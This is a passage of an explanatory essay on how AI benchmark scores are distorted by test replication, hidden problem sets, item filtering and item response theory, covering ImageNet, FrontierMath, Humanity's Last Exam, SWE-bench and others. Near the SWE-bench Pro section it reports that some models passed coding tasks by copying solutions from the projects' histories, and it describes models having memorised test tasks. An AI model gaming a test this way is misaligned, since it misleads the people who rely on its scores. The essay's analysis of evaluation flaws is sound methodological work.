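| Take the images with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

The 14-point range is about as large as the range across all the neural networks tested, except the oldest and its close relatives. A researcher could therefore change one rule and report that image recognition was worse, or slightly better, than everyone believed.

A simple model explains how scores can fall so far while the ranking stays the same. Suppose that a model with skill *s* recognises an image of difficulty *τ* with probability Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the bell-curve function from the previous section. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the model's accuracy is

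Φ( (*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1) )

A harder test set has a higher *μ*, which lowers every model's score but leaves a more skilled model ahead. The published figures fit this well. Applying the inverse of Φ to the best model's two scores gives 0.95 and 0.59, a fall of 0.36. The fall is 0.31 for AlexNet, a much weaker model from 2012 whose score dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the statistical model gives each system a single skill, so it cannot produce reversals like the one Søgaard and colleagues found.

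### The error in the matching

The workers had accepted the matched test set's labels slightly more often than those of the original images, 73% against 71%, so the matched set should have been about as easy, but models scored lower on it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that most of the drop came from the matching itself.

About ten workers judged each image, so an image's measured frequency only roughly estimates its true frequency, the share of all workers who would accept it. ImageNet's makers had already removed most doubtful images, but the candidates for the new test set still included many. Suppose for simplicity that every image is either clear, so that 90% of all workers would accept it, or doubtful, so that 60% would. Suppose also that 80% of the original images are clear but only 20% of the candidates are.

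Exactly eight out of ten workers accept a clear image 19% of the time and a doubtful one 12% of the time. Among original images with eight votes, 86% are clear, because most of the originals were clear to begin with. Among candidates with eight votes, only 29% are clear, and the rest are doubtful images that happened to get more votes than usual. The true frequency averages 86% for the originals and 69% for the candidates. A researcher who pairs them because both got eight votes has replaced an easy image with a harder one, even though no vote was biased.

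The researcher cannot detect the mistake from the original votes, because he or she used them to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that landed heads every time. Based on those ten flips, the kept coins look the same as two-headed coins, and someone would have to flip them again to tell the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes, from 40 workers per image. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements, so the apparent two-point advantage of the new set had been a disadvantage of almost five. They then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the two sets had truly matched:

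- The uncorrected drop was 11.7 points, give or take 1.0.
- Reweighting the new images by the 40 new votes reduced it to 5.7 points. Forty votes are still noisy, so this correction is incomplete.
- A standard statistical correction for the remaining noise brought it to 4.6.
- Modelling the true frequencies directly gave the final estimate of 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

About 70% of the drop came from the matching. The new workers were better screened than those of Recht and colleagues, which might have affected the comparison, but the old votes show the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the old votes per image, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise causes the drop.

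After the correction, each extra point on the old test came with 1.01 points on the new one, give or take 0.09, instead of 1.1. Newer models' gains were therefore about the same on both tests, so there is still no sign that a decade of competition had produced gains that applied only to the old test. The remaining 3.6-point gap could come from differences between individual workers, a change in what workers counted as a good example, or some tuning to the old test.

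The same problem arises when researchers replace the questions in a language model benchmark and use a few human solvers or a few trial runs to match the difficulty of the old and new questions. They can avoid it by choosing the questions with one set of measurements and checking their difficulty with another.

### FrontierMath and o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored below 2%. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% on 18 April 2025, after OpenAI had released o3.

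Epoch AI had not run OpenAI's test. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page gives three possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's: OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI's score may have come from a version with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later one with 290.

The different problems can explain only part of the gap. If all 180 earlier problems stayed in the later set of 290, a model that solved 25% of them (45 problems) would score at least 15.5%, even if it failed all 110 added problems. Epoch AI had taken ten problems out of the later set to publish as examples. If all ten came from the 180 and o3 had solved every one, the minimum would be 12%. Sampling noise could explain the remaining two points, but only if o3 solved almost none of the added problems.

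Results for a smaller model, o3-mini, also suggest that an easier mix of problems was not the main reason for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores. OpenAI reported that the model solved 32% of FrontierMath with a programming tool, while Epoch AI measured 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, quotes OpenAI's separate figure of 28% for the hardest tier, which is more than twice Epoch AI's score on all the problems.

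The way OpenAI ran the test could account for the whole difference. Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, pointed out that the o3 announcement contained two scores, at most 10% and at least 25%. Glazer did not know what the higher score meant, but said it might reflect extreme computing power, tools, scaffolding or majority voting over many attempts. If both scores came from the same problems, the settings alone more than doubled the result. The lower score is consistent with what Epoch AI found later.

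The model had changed too. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and usefulness after the December demonstration. The 25% may therefore have been accurate for a system that no customer could use. Readers who took it as a measure of the product were misled mainly by the settings and the model version, and perhaps a little by the subset.

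### Who had seen the problems

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI planned to withhold. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to The Decoder. A promise not to train on problems doesn't necessarily rule out using them to choose between versions of a model or scaffold.

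If access had inflated OpenAI's scores, its models should do better on the problems whose solutions it has than on the others. Epoch AI has published this comparison for two later models, in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 is an extra set of the hardest problems, added after the o3 dispute.

| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
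| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT‑5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT‑5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT‑5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce. On Tiers 1–3, GPT‑5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, but the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, and OpenAI also has the text of the held-out problems in those tiers. The comparison gives no good evidence that access helped. It is also a weak test, because the held-out problems may be easier or harder than the others. Epoch AI could check this with models from companies that have seen none of the problems. If those models also do better on the held-out part of Tier 4, that part is easier.

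Another way to hold difficulty steady is to keep the questions and change only their wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea et al., 2025) used GPT‑4o mini to rephrase almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six well-known benchmarks, five times each, and tested 34 models on the rephrased versions. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable.

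The questions were reworded rather than replaced, so a model that has memorised an answer may still recognise the question. Some rewordings may also have made questions less clear, which would lower scores regardless of memorisation. The stable ranking offers limited reassurance, because the models' average scores on the original questions ranged from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%, and models that far apart will keep their order on almost any test. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment can't show whether today's closely matched leaders would keep their order.

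### Secret questions and public methods

Truong and colleagues argue that a benchmark's maker should keep its *content* private and make its *design* public. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Truong and colleagues argue for secrecy by treating testing as a game in which the benchmark's maker first decides what to reward, and the developer then decides whether to improve the model in general or tune it to the test. If the developer can see the questions, tuning is often the easier way to a high score. If the questions are hidden and keep changing, the developer cannot predict which ones will count, so tuning to particular questions helps less. Truong and colleagues also draw on an economic model in which the evaluator hides how much weight each of several measures will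 get, which leads a cautious developer to spread its effort over all of them. In some conditions, hiding the weights works better than any scheme with published weights.

In other theoretical models that Truong and colleagues review, hiding the rule makes the evaluation less accurate, or gives an advantage to groups that pool what they have learned about it. Truong and colleagues made no new measurements, and much of the theory comes from work on other problems, such as people who change their behaviour to get past an automated screening system. The theory gives a reason to expect less tuning on a private test, but no estimate of the effect on scores.

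One of their case studies is the SAT, an American college admission test. It comes close to what they recommend because its makers guard the questions but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. An AI benchmark is harder to guard, because an evaluator who tests a company's model over the internet has to send it every question, and the company can store them. A private set therefore stays private only if its maker keeps replacing questions, and each replacement raises the problem of matching new questions to old ones, which misled the ImageNet researchers.

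Keeping questions secret doesn't prevent selective reporting either. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users compare two anonymous answers to a question of their own, so developers cannot know the questions in advance. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. If all 27 were equally good, the best would still score about two standard errors above their average by luck alone, by the same calculation as for the best of ten comparisons.

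Outsiders also cannot check how an evaluator chose the hidden questions. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to model developers. Truong and colleagues warn that its tests may resemble the data it sells, which would favour its customers. Only someone who can see both the tests and the data could check this. The proposal by Truong and colleagues makes the problem worse in one respect, because it would hide the scoring thresholds and the rule for combining results as well as the questions. An evaluator could then change the rule after seeing the scores without outsiders knowing.

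Secrecy can also let errors persist. Outside researchers found the faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions, but they could read only 12 of FrontierMath's 350 problems. In June 2026, about 19 months after announcing FrontierMath, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. Scores from before the change, including both disputed figures for o3, therefore come from a different test than later scores, although the benchmark's name is the same.

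## Removing and selecting test questions

Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 to make the test more accurate. Other researchers filter questions to make a test harder, cheaper or less open to dispute. Filtering can change how high models score, how far apart they appear and how fast they seem to improve, even when the models themselves are unchanged.

### Four kinds of filter

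| Filter | Items it keeps | Scores | Gaps between models | Gains over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validity | Clear questions with correct answers and fair grading | Rise | Usually widen in proportion | Usually widen in proportion |
| Expert agreement | Questions that experts answer alike | Usually rise | Can shrink among the best models | Stop sooner, as scores near 100% |
| Difficulty | Items that people rate as hard | Fall | Shrink while models fail almost everything | Start slowly, then speed up |
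| Model failure | Items that existing models got wrong | Fall, to zero in the run used for selection | Count against the models used for selection | Look too large |

Researchers can also choose items by their estimated discrimination, and some developers drop tasks, including AI-research tasks, that their models have saturated.

The effect of a validity filter can be calculated simply if no model can pass a faulty item. A model that solves a share *q* of the sound items then scores (1 − *ρ*)*q* on the whole test, where *ρ* is the share of items that are faulty. If 30% of the items are faulty, models that solve 50% and 60% of the sound ones score 35% and 42%. Removing the faulty items raises these scores to 50% and 60%, so the gap grows from 7 points to 10. In practice, a filter can also change the order of the models, because some faulty items can be passed with a wrong answer and some models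 have memorised the official answers.

Filtering for expert agreement removes ambiguous questions, as intended. But experts also disagree when only one of them knows the answer, so the filter removes some of the hardest valid questions too. The best models then reach the maximum score sooner.

The effect of a difficulty filter depends on how strong the models are. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, suppose one model has skill 0 and a better one has skill 0.5. They score 50% and 69% on items of difficulty 0, but only 2% and 7% on items of difficulty 2, so the gap shrinks from 19 points to about 4. As models improve, equal steps in skill produce larger gains on the hard items until scores pass 50%.

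### Keeping what a model fails

Suppose a model solves each of 500 hard items 20% of the time and each of 500 easy items 80% of the time. A researcher who wants a harder test runs the model once and keeps the items it fails, about 400 hard ones and 100 easy ones. The model's score on these 500 items is 0% because the researcher kept only its failures. On a second run, the same model solves about 80 of the hard items and 80 of the easy ones, for a score of about 32%. A company that released the same model under a new name could report a gain of 32 points.

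The 100 easy items are in the test only because the model was unlucky on them, and bad luck doesn't carry over to the next run. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If *p* is the model's chance of solving an item, its expected score on the second run is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the average of 1 − *p*. This score is zero only if the model either always solves or always fails each item.

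The researcher can reduce the effect by running the model several times and keeping only the items it fails every time:

| Selection runs | Items kept | Score in those runs | Score in the next run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 0% | 32% |
| 2 | 340 | 0% | 24% |
| 3 | 260 | 0% | 21% |
| 5 | 164 | 0% | 20% |

Extra runs soon remove the easy items, but the old model's score on the remaining items levels off at 20%, its true rate on the hard ones. Comparing a later score with the 0% from selection therefore still shows a false gain of 20 points. To find the real baseline, the researcher has to run the old model again after choosing the items.

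Selection also distorts comparisons with other models. Suppose a second model is equally good overall, with the same mix of 20% and 80% chances, but its strengths are unrelated to the first model's. After selection by a single run of the first model, the second model scores 50% on the 500 remaining items and the first scores 32%. Real models share many strengths, so the bias is usually smaller.

### How Humanity's Last Exam was filtered

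*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a large test that used this kind of selection. Before contributors could submit a question, the organisers' software tried it on GPT‑4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also tried text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could be submitted if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. The public exam has 2,500 questions.

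Requiring four to six models to fail works much like repeating the run, as long as the same questions are hard for all the models. But contributors could weaken this protection by changing a question and trying again. Phan and colleagues encouraged them to make changes, such as adding answer choices, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. If each of six models has an independent 20% chance of solving a question, all six fail 26% of the time. If a contributor tries four slightly different wordings, the chance of getting the question through rises to 70%.

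Phan and colleagues then tested the models again on the finished exam. GPT‑4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The researchers attributed these scores to chance variation and lucky guesses, and warned that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Those effects can explain only a few points of the later gains, and by early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro scored 40% on the text-only questions. The filter did not obviously disadvantage the models used in it, since two models that were not used, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, had similar scores of 3.0% and 6.6%.

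A more serious side effect is that selecting questions that models fail also selects for wrong answer keys. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is counted as failing, and the question passes the filter. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of them passed. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 16%. Reviewers could have caught these errors, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to check a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes.

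Other researchers have applied the opposite filter to the same exam. *FUSE* (2026), a study of methods for picking the best of 50 answers, used 649 of the questions and left out any that none of the 50 answers got right. This was sensible, because no method can pick a correct answer if there isn't one. Individual answers were correct 52.1% of the time on average, but that figure can't be compared with scores on the full exam.

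### How many questions are faulty?

Phan and colleagues invited corrections after the exam's release and had experts audit samples of its questions. Their estimate of the error rate depended on how much disagreement they required before counting a question as disputed.

| Check on Humanity's Last Exam | Share disputed or faulty |
| --- | --- |
| Several reviewers and a reply from the question's author, public exam | 15.4% |
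| The same procedure, biology, chemistry and health questions | about 18% |
| One dissenting reviewer is enough, biology, chemistry and health questions | 25% |

Outside checks also found many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions, accepted 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain. Many of the corrections affected only the explanation of the answer, which graders ignore, so the share of questions that gave wrong scores is lower than the 73% that were corrected or labelled uncertain.

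Zhai and colleagues tested models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only those where the question or the official answer had changed.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed ones, original | Changed ones, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT‑5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
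| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Judging by the size of the gains, about a quarter of the questions tested must have had a changed question or answer. The models kept their overall order, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT‑5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, and GPT‑5.2 overtook it on the changed questions. Fixing faulty items widens gaps in the simple calculation above, but it narrowed this one because Gemini 3 Pro had matched more of the original answers. Exposure to the published answers could explain this, but so could corrections that merely made a question clearer.

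The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and treated strong disagreement with the official answer as a warning sign. Experts made the final decisions, but a correction prompted by the models' answers will tend to agree with those answers.

Filtering for agreement can also change what a test covers. Zhai and colleagues attempted corrections only in mathematics, the natural sciences and computing, where experts can settle who is right. Questions from engineering and the humanities more often ended up labelled uncertain. A researcher who drops all 689 uncertain questions gets a more reliable but narrower test, and a high score on it is weaker evidence that a model's knowledge is broad.

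### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, a set of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA's makers gave each question to two experts in the subject and to three skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. Broadly, a question entered Diamond if both experts answered it correctly and most of the non-experts did not. This rule is meant to select questions that are hard to look up but have a defensible answer.

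Diamond's makers selected questions using people's answers, not a model's, so human scores rebound in the way described above and model scores do not. Suppose experts answer half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 40%, for an average of 65%. Two experts would both be right on 81% of the easier half and 16% of the harder half. If only those questions are kept, the two experts have scored 100% on them, but a new expert would score 82%. Non-experts look weaker on the selected questions than they would on a second try. A claim that a model "beats experts" on Diamond therefore needs a human score from people who did not help choose the questions.

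### BIG-Bench Hard and its replacement

BIG-Bench is a collection of 204 language tasks, each with its own set of questions, that 450 researchers contributed, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). BIG-Bench Hard is a subset of 23 of them. As Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, explain, its makers excluded several groups of tasks:

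- tasks with fewer than 103 questions or more than three subtasks;
- tasks without scores from human raters;
- tasks that software could not grade by multiple choice or exact match;
- tasks on which the best reported model beat the average human rater.

The makers selected on failure here too, but they selected whole tasks, and a task's average is much less noisy than the result on a single question. Suppose the true task scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. Noise then accounts for 3²/(15² + 3²), or about 4%, of the variance in measured scores. A task that scored 20 points below average should rise by less than a point on a retest, compared with 32 points in the single-question example.

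A larger part of the early gain on BIG-Bench Hard came from a change in prompts. The models had failed these tasks when asked for a direct answer, but their scores rose when researchers gave them worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with OpenAI's Codex, using examples with deliberately illogical reasoning. The model did almost as well as with logical examples, so the gain is weak evidence that it had learned to reason from them. Results on the 23 tasks also don't show how much the new prompts would have helped on the other 181, which the benchmark's makers had excluded for various reasons.

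By 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder one. The researchers tested every draft on two of Google's own models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini "Thinking" model, and kept making the tasks harder until both scored below 70%. In one task, models had to work out whether expressions such as "(not True) or False" were true. Lengthening the expressions did not make the task harder, because a model solved them by writing a line of code, so the researchers replaced some of the words "True" and "False" with factual statements, such as one about the capital of Canada.

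Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the tasks to the weaknesses of two models may make comparisons with other models unfair. On the finished benchmark, the Gemini Thinking model scored 20.2% and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 44.8%. Selection may explain some of that gap, but the gap is too large to attribute to selection without further evidence. The scores also depend on how they are averaged. They used the harmonic mean, which a few very low task scores pull down sharply. With a plain average over questions, o3-mini scored 54.2%. DeepSeek R1 beat every general-purpose model on the plain average but fell behind two of them on the harmonic mean.

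### SWE-bench Verified

To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three reviewers check each task and removed it if any one of them judged it invalid. OpenAI did this partly because it used SWE-bench scores to help judge whether its models had reached the "Medium" level of autonomy risk. It found that 38.3% of the reviewed tasks had descriptions that were too vague and 61.1% had unfair tests. One task required a fix to produce a warning in exact words that the description didn't mention.

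The rise in GPT‑4o's score from 16% to 33.2% gives a rough idea of what OpenAI removed. If GPT‑4o had solved 33.2% of the tasks OpenAI kept, which were 31.7% of the total, those tasks account for 10.5 of the original 16 points. The other 5.5 points came from the removed tasks, so GPT‑4o had solved about 8% of those. OpenAI therefore removed some workable tasks along with the broken ones, as it said it expected to. The share of tasks that would take a developer more than an hour also fell, from 22% to 9%, but scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty. That did not happen with SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset whose makers had simply chosen easier tasks.

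In February 2026 OpenAI said that the filtered test had lost its value. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that o3 often failed, running the model 64 times on each task and having at least six engineers examine each one. It reported that 35.5% of the 138 had tests that required details such as a specific function name, 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other serious faults.

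These roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, a large share for a test that had passed such a strict review. Even a strict review can leave many faulty tasks in a test if faults were common to begin with. Suppose two thirds of the original tasks were faulty, each reviewer missed 40% of the faults, and each wrongly objected to 15% of the sound tasks. Then 6% of the faulty tasks would get past all three reviewers, as would 61% of the sound ones, so about 17% of the surviving tasks would be faulty.

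A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% left little room for legitimate improvement. But GPT‑5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

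OpenAI then had GPT‑5 question GPT‑5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT‑5 had access to the answers and might have revealed some, so OpenAI checked for leaks with another model and reviewed the strongest cases by hand. This is good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points of any model's score came from memorization.

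OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that recommendation too. In eight months the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which software flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who audited the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

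The second audit was more balanced than the first, because OpenAI also looked for tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. The other faults mostly make a task harder to pass. If every task with one of those faults were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 75 to 77%. The record is 80.3%, so either some of these tasks are harder than they should be but still solvable, or models are passing them with knowledge from elsewhere.

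### Very small subsets

Researchers also shorten tests to save money. A *micro-benchmark* is a small set of questions from a benchmark, sometimes only ten, that is meant to rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested six ways of choosing the questions, including random choice. They used results from more than 360 models on four well-known benchmarks. For each micro-benchmark, they measured how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark had to be for the micro-benchmark to rank the better model higher at least 80% of the time.

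With ten questions, no method of choosing them could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or 6.5 points apart on GPQA. The best method at this size, Anchor Points, groups questions on which models behave alike and takes one from each group. Random choice did much worse, needing a gap of 20 points on MMLU. But with about 250 questions, random choice was about as good as the other methods, and all of them could rank models 2 points apart.

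Small subsets are least useful for comparing similar models. Among 32 models of the same size, 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 25 questions could not rank those pairs reliably. Even 1,000 questions could not reliably rank 21% of the pairs. Yauney and colleagues also set a fairly low standard for reliability, which is getting the order right 80% of the time. That requires a lead of about 0.84 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for statistical significance at the usual level. If a subset can rank models 2 points apart by their standard, the gap must be nearly 5 points to be significant.

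The same limit applies to subsets that researchers choose for difficulty. Only 45 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take a developer more than an hour. A score of 50% on those tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points, so the subset can distinguish a strong model from a weak one but not one leading model from another.

### When filtering is worth the cost

The best reason to remove a task is that it is invalid. A task that rejects correct repairs does not measure programming skill, and leaving such tasks in a test for dangerous abilities can make a model seem safer than it is. The main risk is bias from auditing only the tasks that models fail. Auditing a random sample, including tasks that models solved, avoids this bias but takes more work because many of the sampled tasks turn out to be sound.

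Keeping only the questions that existing models fail has practical benefits. When models already score 90%, most of the questions cost money to run without helping to distinguish the best models. Phan and colleagues also saved their reviewers from reading tens of thousands of submissions that existing models could already answer. Test makers can easily avoid the false gain by rerunning the old models on the finished test and publishing those scores as the starting point, as Phan and colleagues did. The bias against the models used for selection is harder to remove, but test makers can spread it out by using models from several companies, and rankings can mark which models were used.

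Testing the same model on the questions before and after filtering shows how much the filter changed the score. If OpenAI had published only GPT‑4o's score on SWE-bench Verified, a reader comparing it with older results on the original SWE-bench could have mistaken the filter's effect for a doubling of ability.

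## Item response theory and selection by discrimination

Retesting an old model on a filtered set of questions shows how much the filter changed its score, but not how scores on different sets compare. Item response theory (IRT), a family of methods from psychology and educational testing, is designed to allow that comparison by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the items together. Researchers also use these estimates to choose which items to keep, and this choice can make the same improvement look thirty times as large.

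### The two-parameter model

The most common version of IRT gives each AI model one number, its ability *θ* (theta), and each item two. The item's difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has an even chance of solving it. Its discrimination *a* describes how sharply the chance rises with ability near that point. If *P* is the chance of solving the item, the odds of success are *P*/(1 − *P*), and the theory assumes that their logarithm rises in a straight line with ability:

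ln( *P* / (1 − *P*) ) = *a*(*θ* − *b*)

Solving for *P* gives the two-parameter model:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half. The curve is S-shaped and, with suitable scaling, differs from the bell-curve function Φ in the earlier sections by less than one percentage point. Epoch AI fits a similar curve to whole benchmarks for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

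Suppose a company's models gain one unit of ability every year, and a researcher could test them on any of three sets of items. Within each set, all items are alike.

| Ability | Sharp items (*a* = 2, *b* = 0.5) | Flat items (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5) | Easy items (*a* = 2, *b* = −2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 5% | 32% | 88.1% |
| 0 | 27% | 44% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 73% | 56% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 95% | 68% | almost 100% |
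| 3 | 99% | 78% | almost 100% |

When ability rises from 0 to 1, the score rises by 46 points on the sharp items, 12 on the flat items and 1.6 on the easy ones. The sharp items also make a steady rise in ability look like a sudden leap and then a slowdown, with yearly gains of 22, 46, 22 and 4 points. On the flat items, the yearly gains are 12, 12, 12 and 10 points.

The sharp items still measure ability between 0 and 1 more precisely. With 200 items in each set, the gain is about 10 standard errors on the sharp items, 2.5 on the flat ones and 1.5 on the easy ones. But the 46-point gain and the 12-point gain reflect the same progress. A researcher who knew *a* and *b* for every item could convert each score back into ability and would find a gain of about 1 on any of the three sets, with very different margins of error.

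### Item information

Statisticians measure how much an item contributes to an ability estimate by its *information*. An item is useful if the chance of solving it changes quickly with ability and the answer is not too noisy. The slope of the curve is *aP*(1 − *P*), and a single right-or-wrong answer has variance *P*(1 − *P*). Information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

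An item's information peaks at *a*²/4, where the model has an even chance of answering correctly, so doubling the item's discrimination quadruples its peak information. The information of independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. To measure a model of ability 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3, a researcher needs about 11 of the sharp items, 178 of the flat ones or 418 of the easy ones. Researchers choose items by discrimination mainly because they then need fewer of them.

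### How researchers fit the curves

In practice nobody knows *a* and *b* in advance. Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each item and a 1 or 0 in each cell, and look for the abilities and item properties that make this table most probable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe a way to do this in turns:

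1. Hold the items' difficulty and discrimination fixed and find the best ability for each model.
2. Hold the abilities fixed and find the best difficulty and discrimination for each item.
3. Rescale everything and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The third step is necessary because the formula has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each model's chance of answering each question correctly the same. Researchers often set the average ability in their group of models to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. One unit of ability is then a larger improvement in a group that runs from tiny models to the best available than in a group of models with similar ability.

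Two models with the same accuracy can get different fitted abilities in the two-parameter version, because it weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination. Suppose a test has 50 high-discrimination items (*a* = 2) and 50 low-discrimination items (*a* = 0.5). One model solves 40 of the high-discrimination items and 20 of the others, while a second model solves 20 and 40. Both score 60%, but the first gets 72% of the weighted points and the second 48%, so the first has a higher fitted ability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that average accuracy and IRT ability are two different definitions of capability, and that researchers who switch between them without saying so risk being misread. Weighting items by discrimination is a milder form of selecting them by it, because an item with a weight near zero has almost no effect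 on the fitted ability.

Other versions of IRT have fewer or more numbers per item:

| Version | Added number | Chance of a correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-parameter (Rasch) | Difficulty *b* | 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*))) |
| Two-parameter | Discrimination *a* | 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))) |
| Three-parameter | Floor *c*, for guessing | *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))) |
| Four-parameter | Ceiling *d*, for items that even the best may miss | *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))) |

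In one-parameter item response theory, every correct answer has the same weight, so models tested on the same items rank the same as they do by accuracy. The floor, which is the probability of answering correctly by guessing, matters for multiple-choice questions. If a model can guess among four options, the peak information of a highly discriminating item falls from 1 to about 0.6, because some correct answers are luck.

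The best version depends on the data. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared the versions on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, which ruled out the one-parameter version. Adding a floor improved the fit on only one benchmark by one common criterion, and on none by a stricter one.

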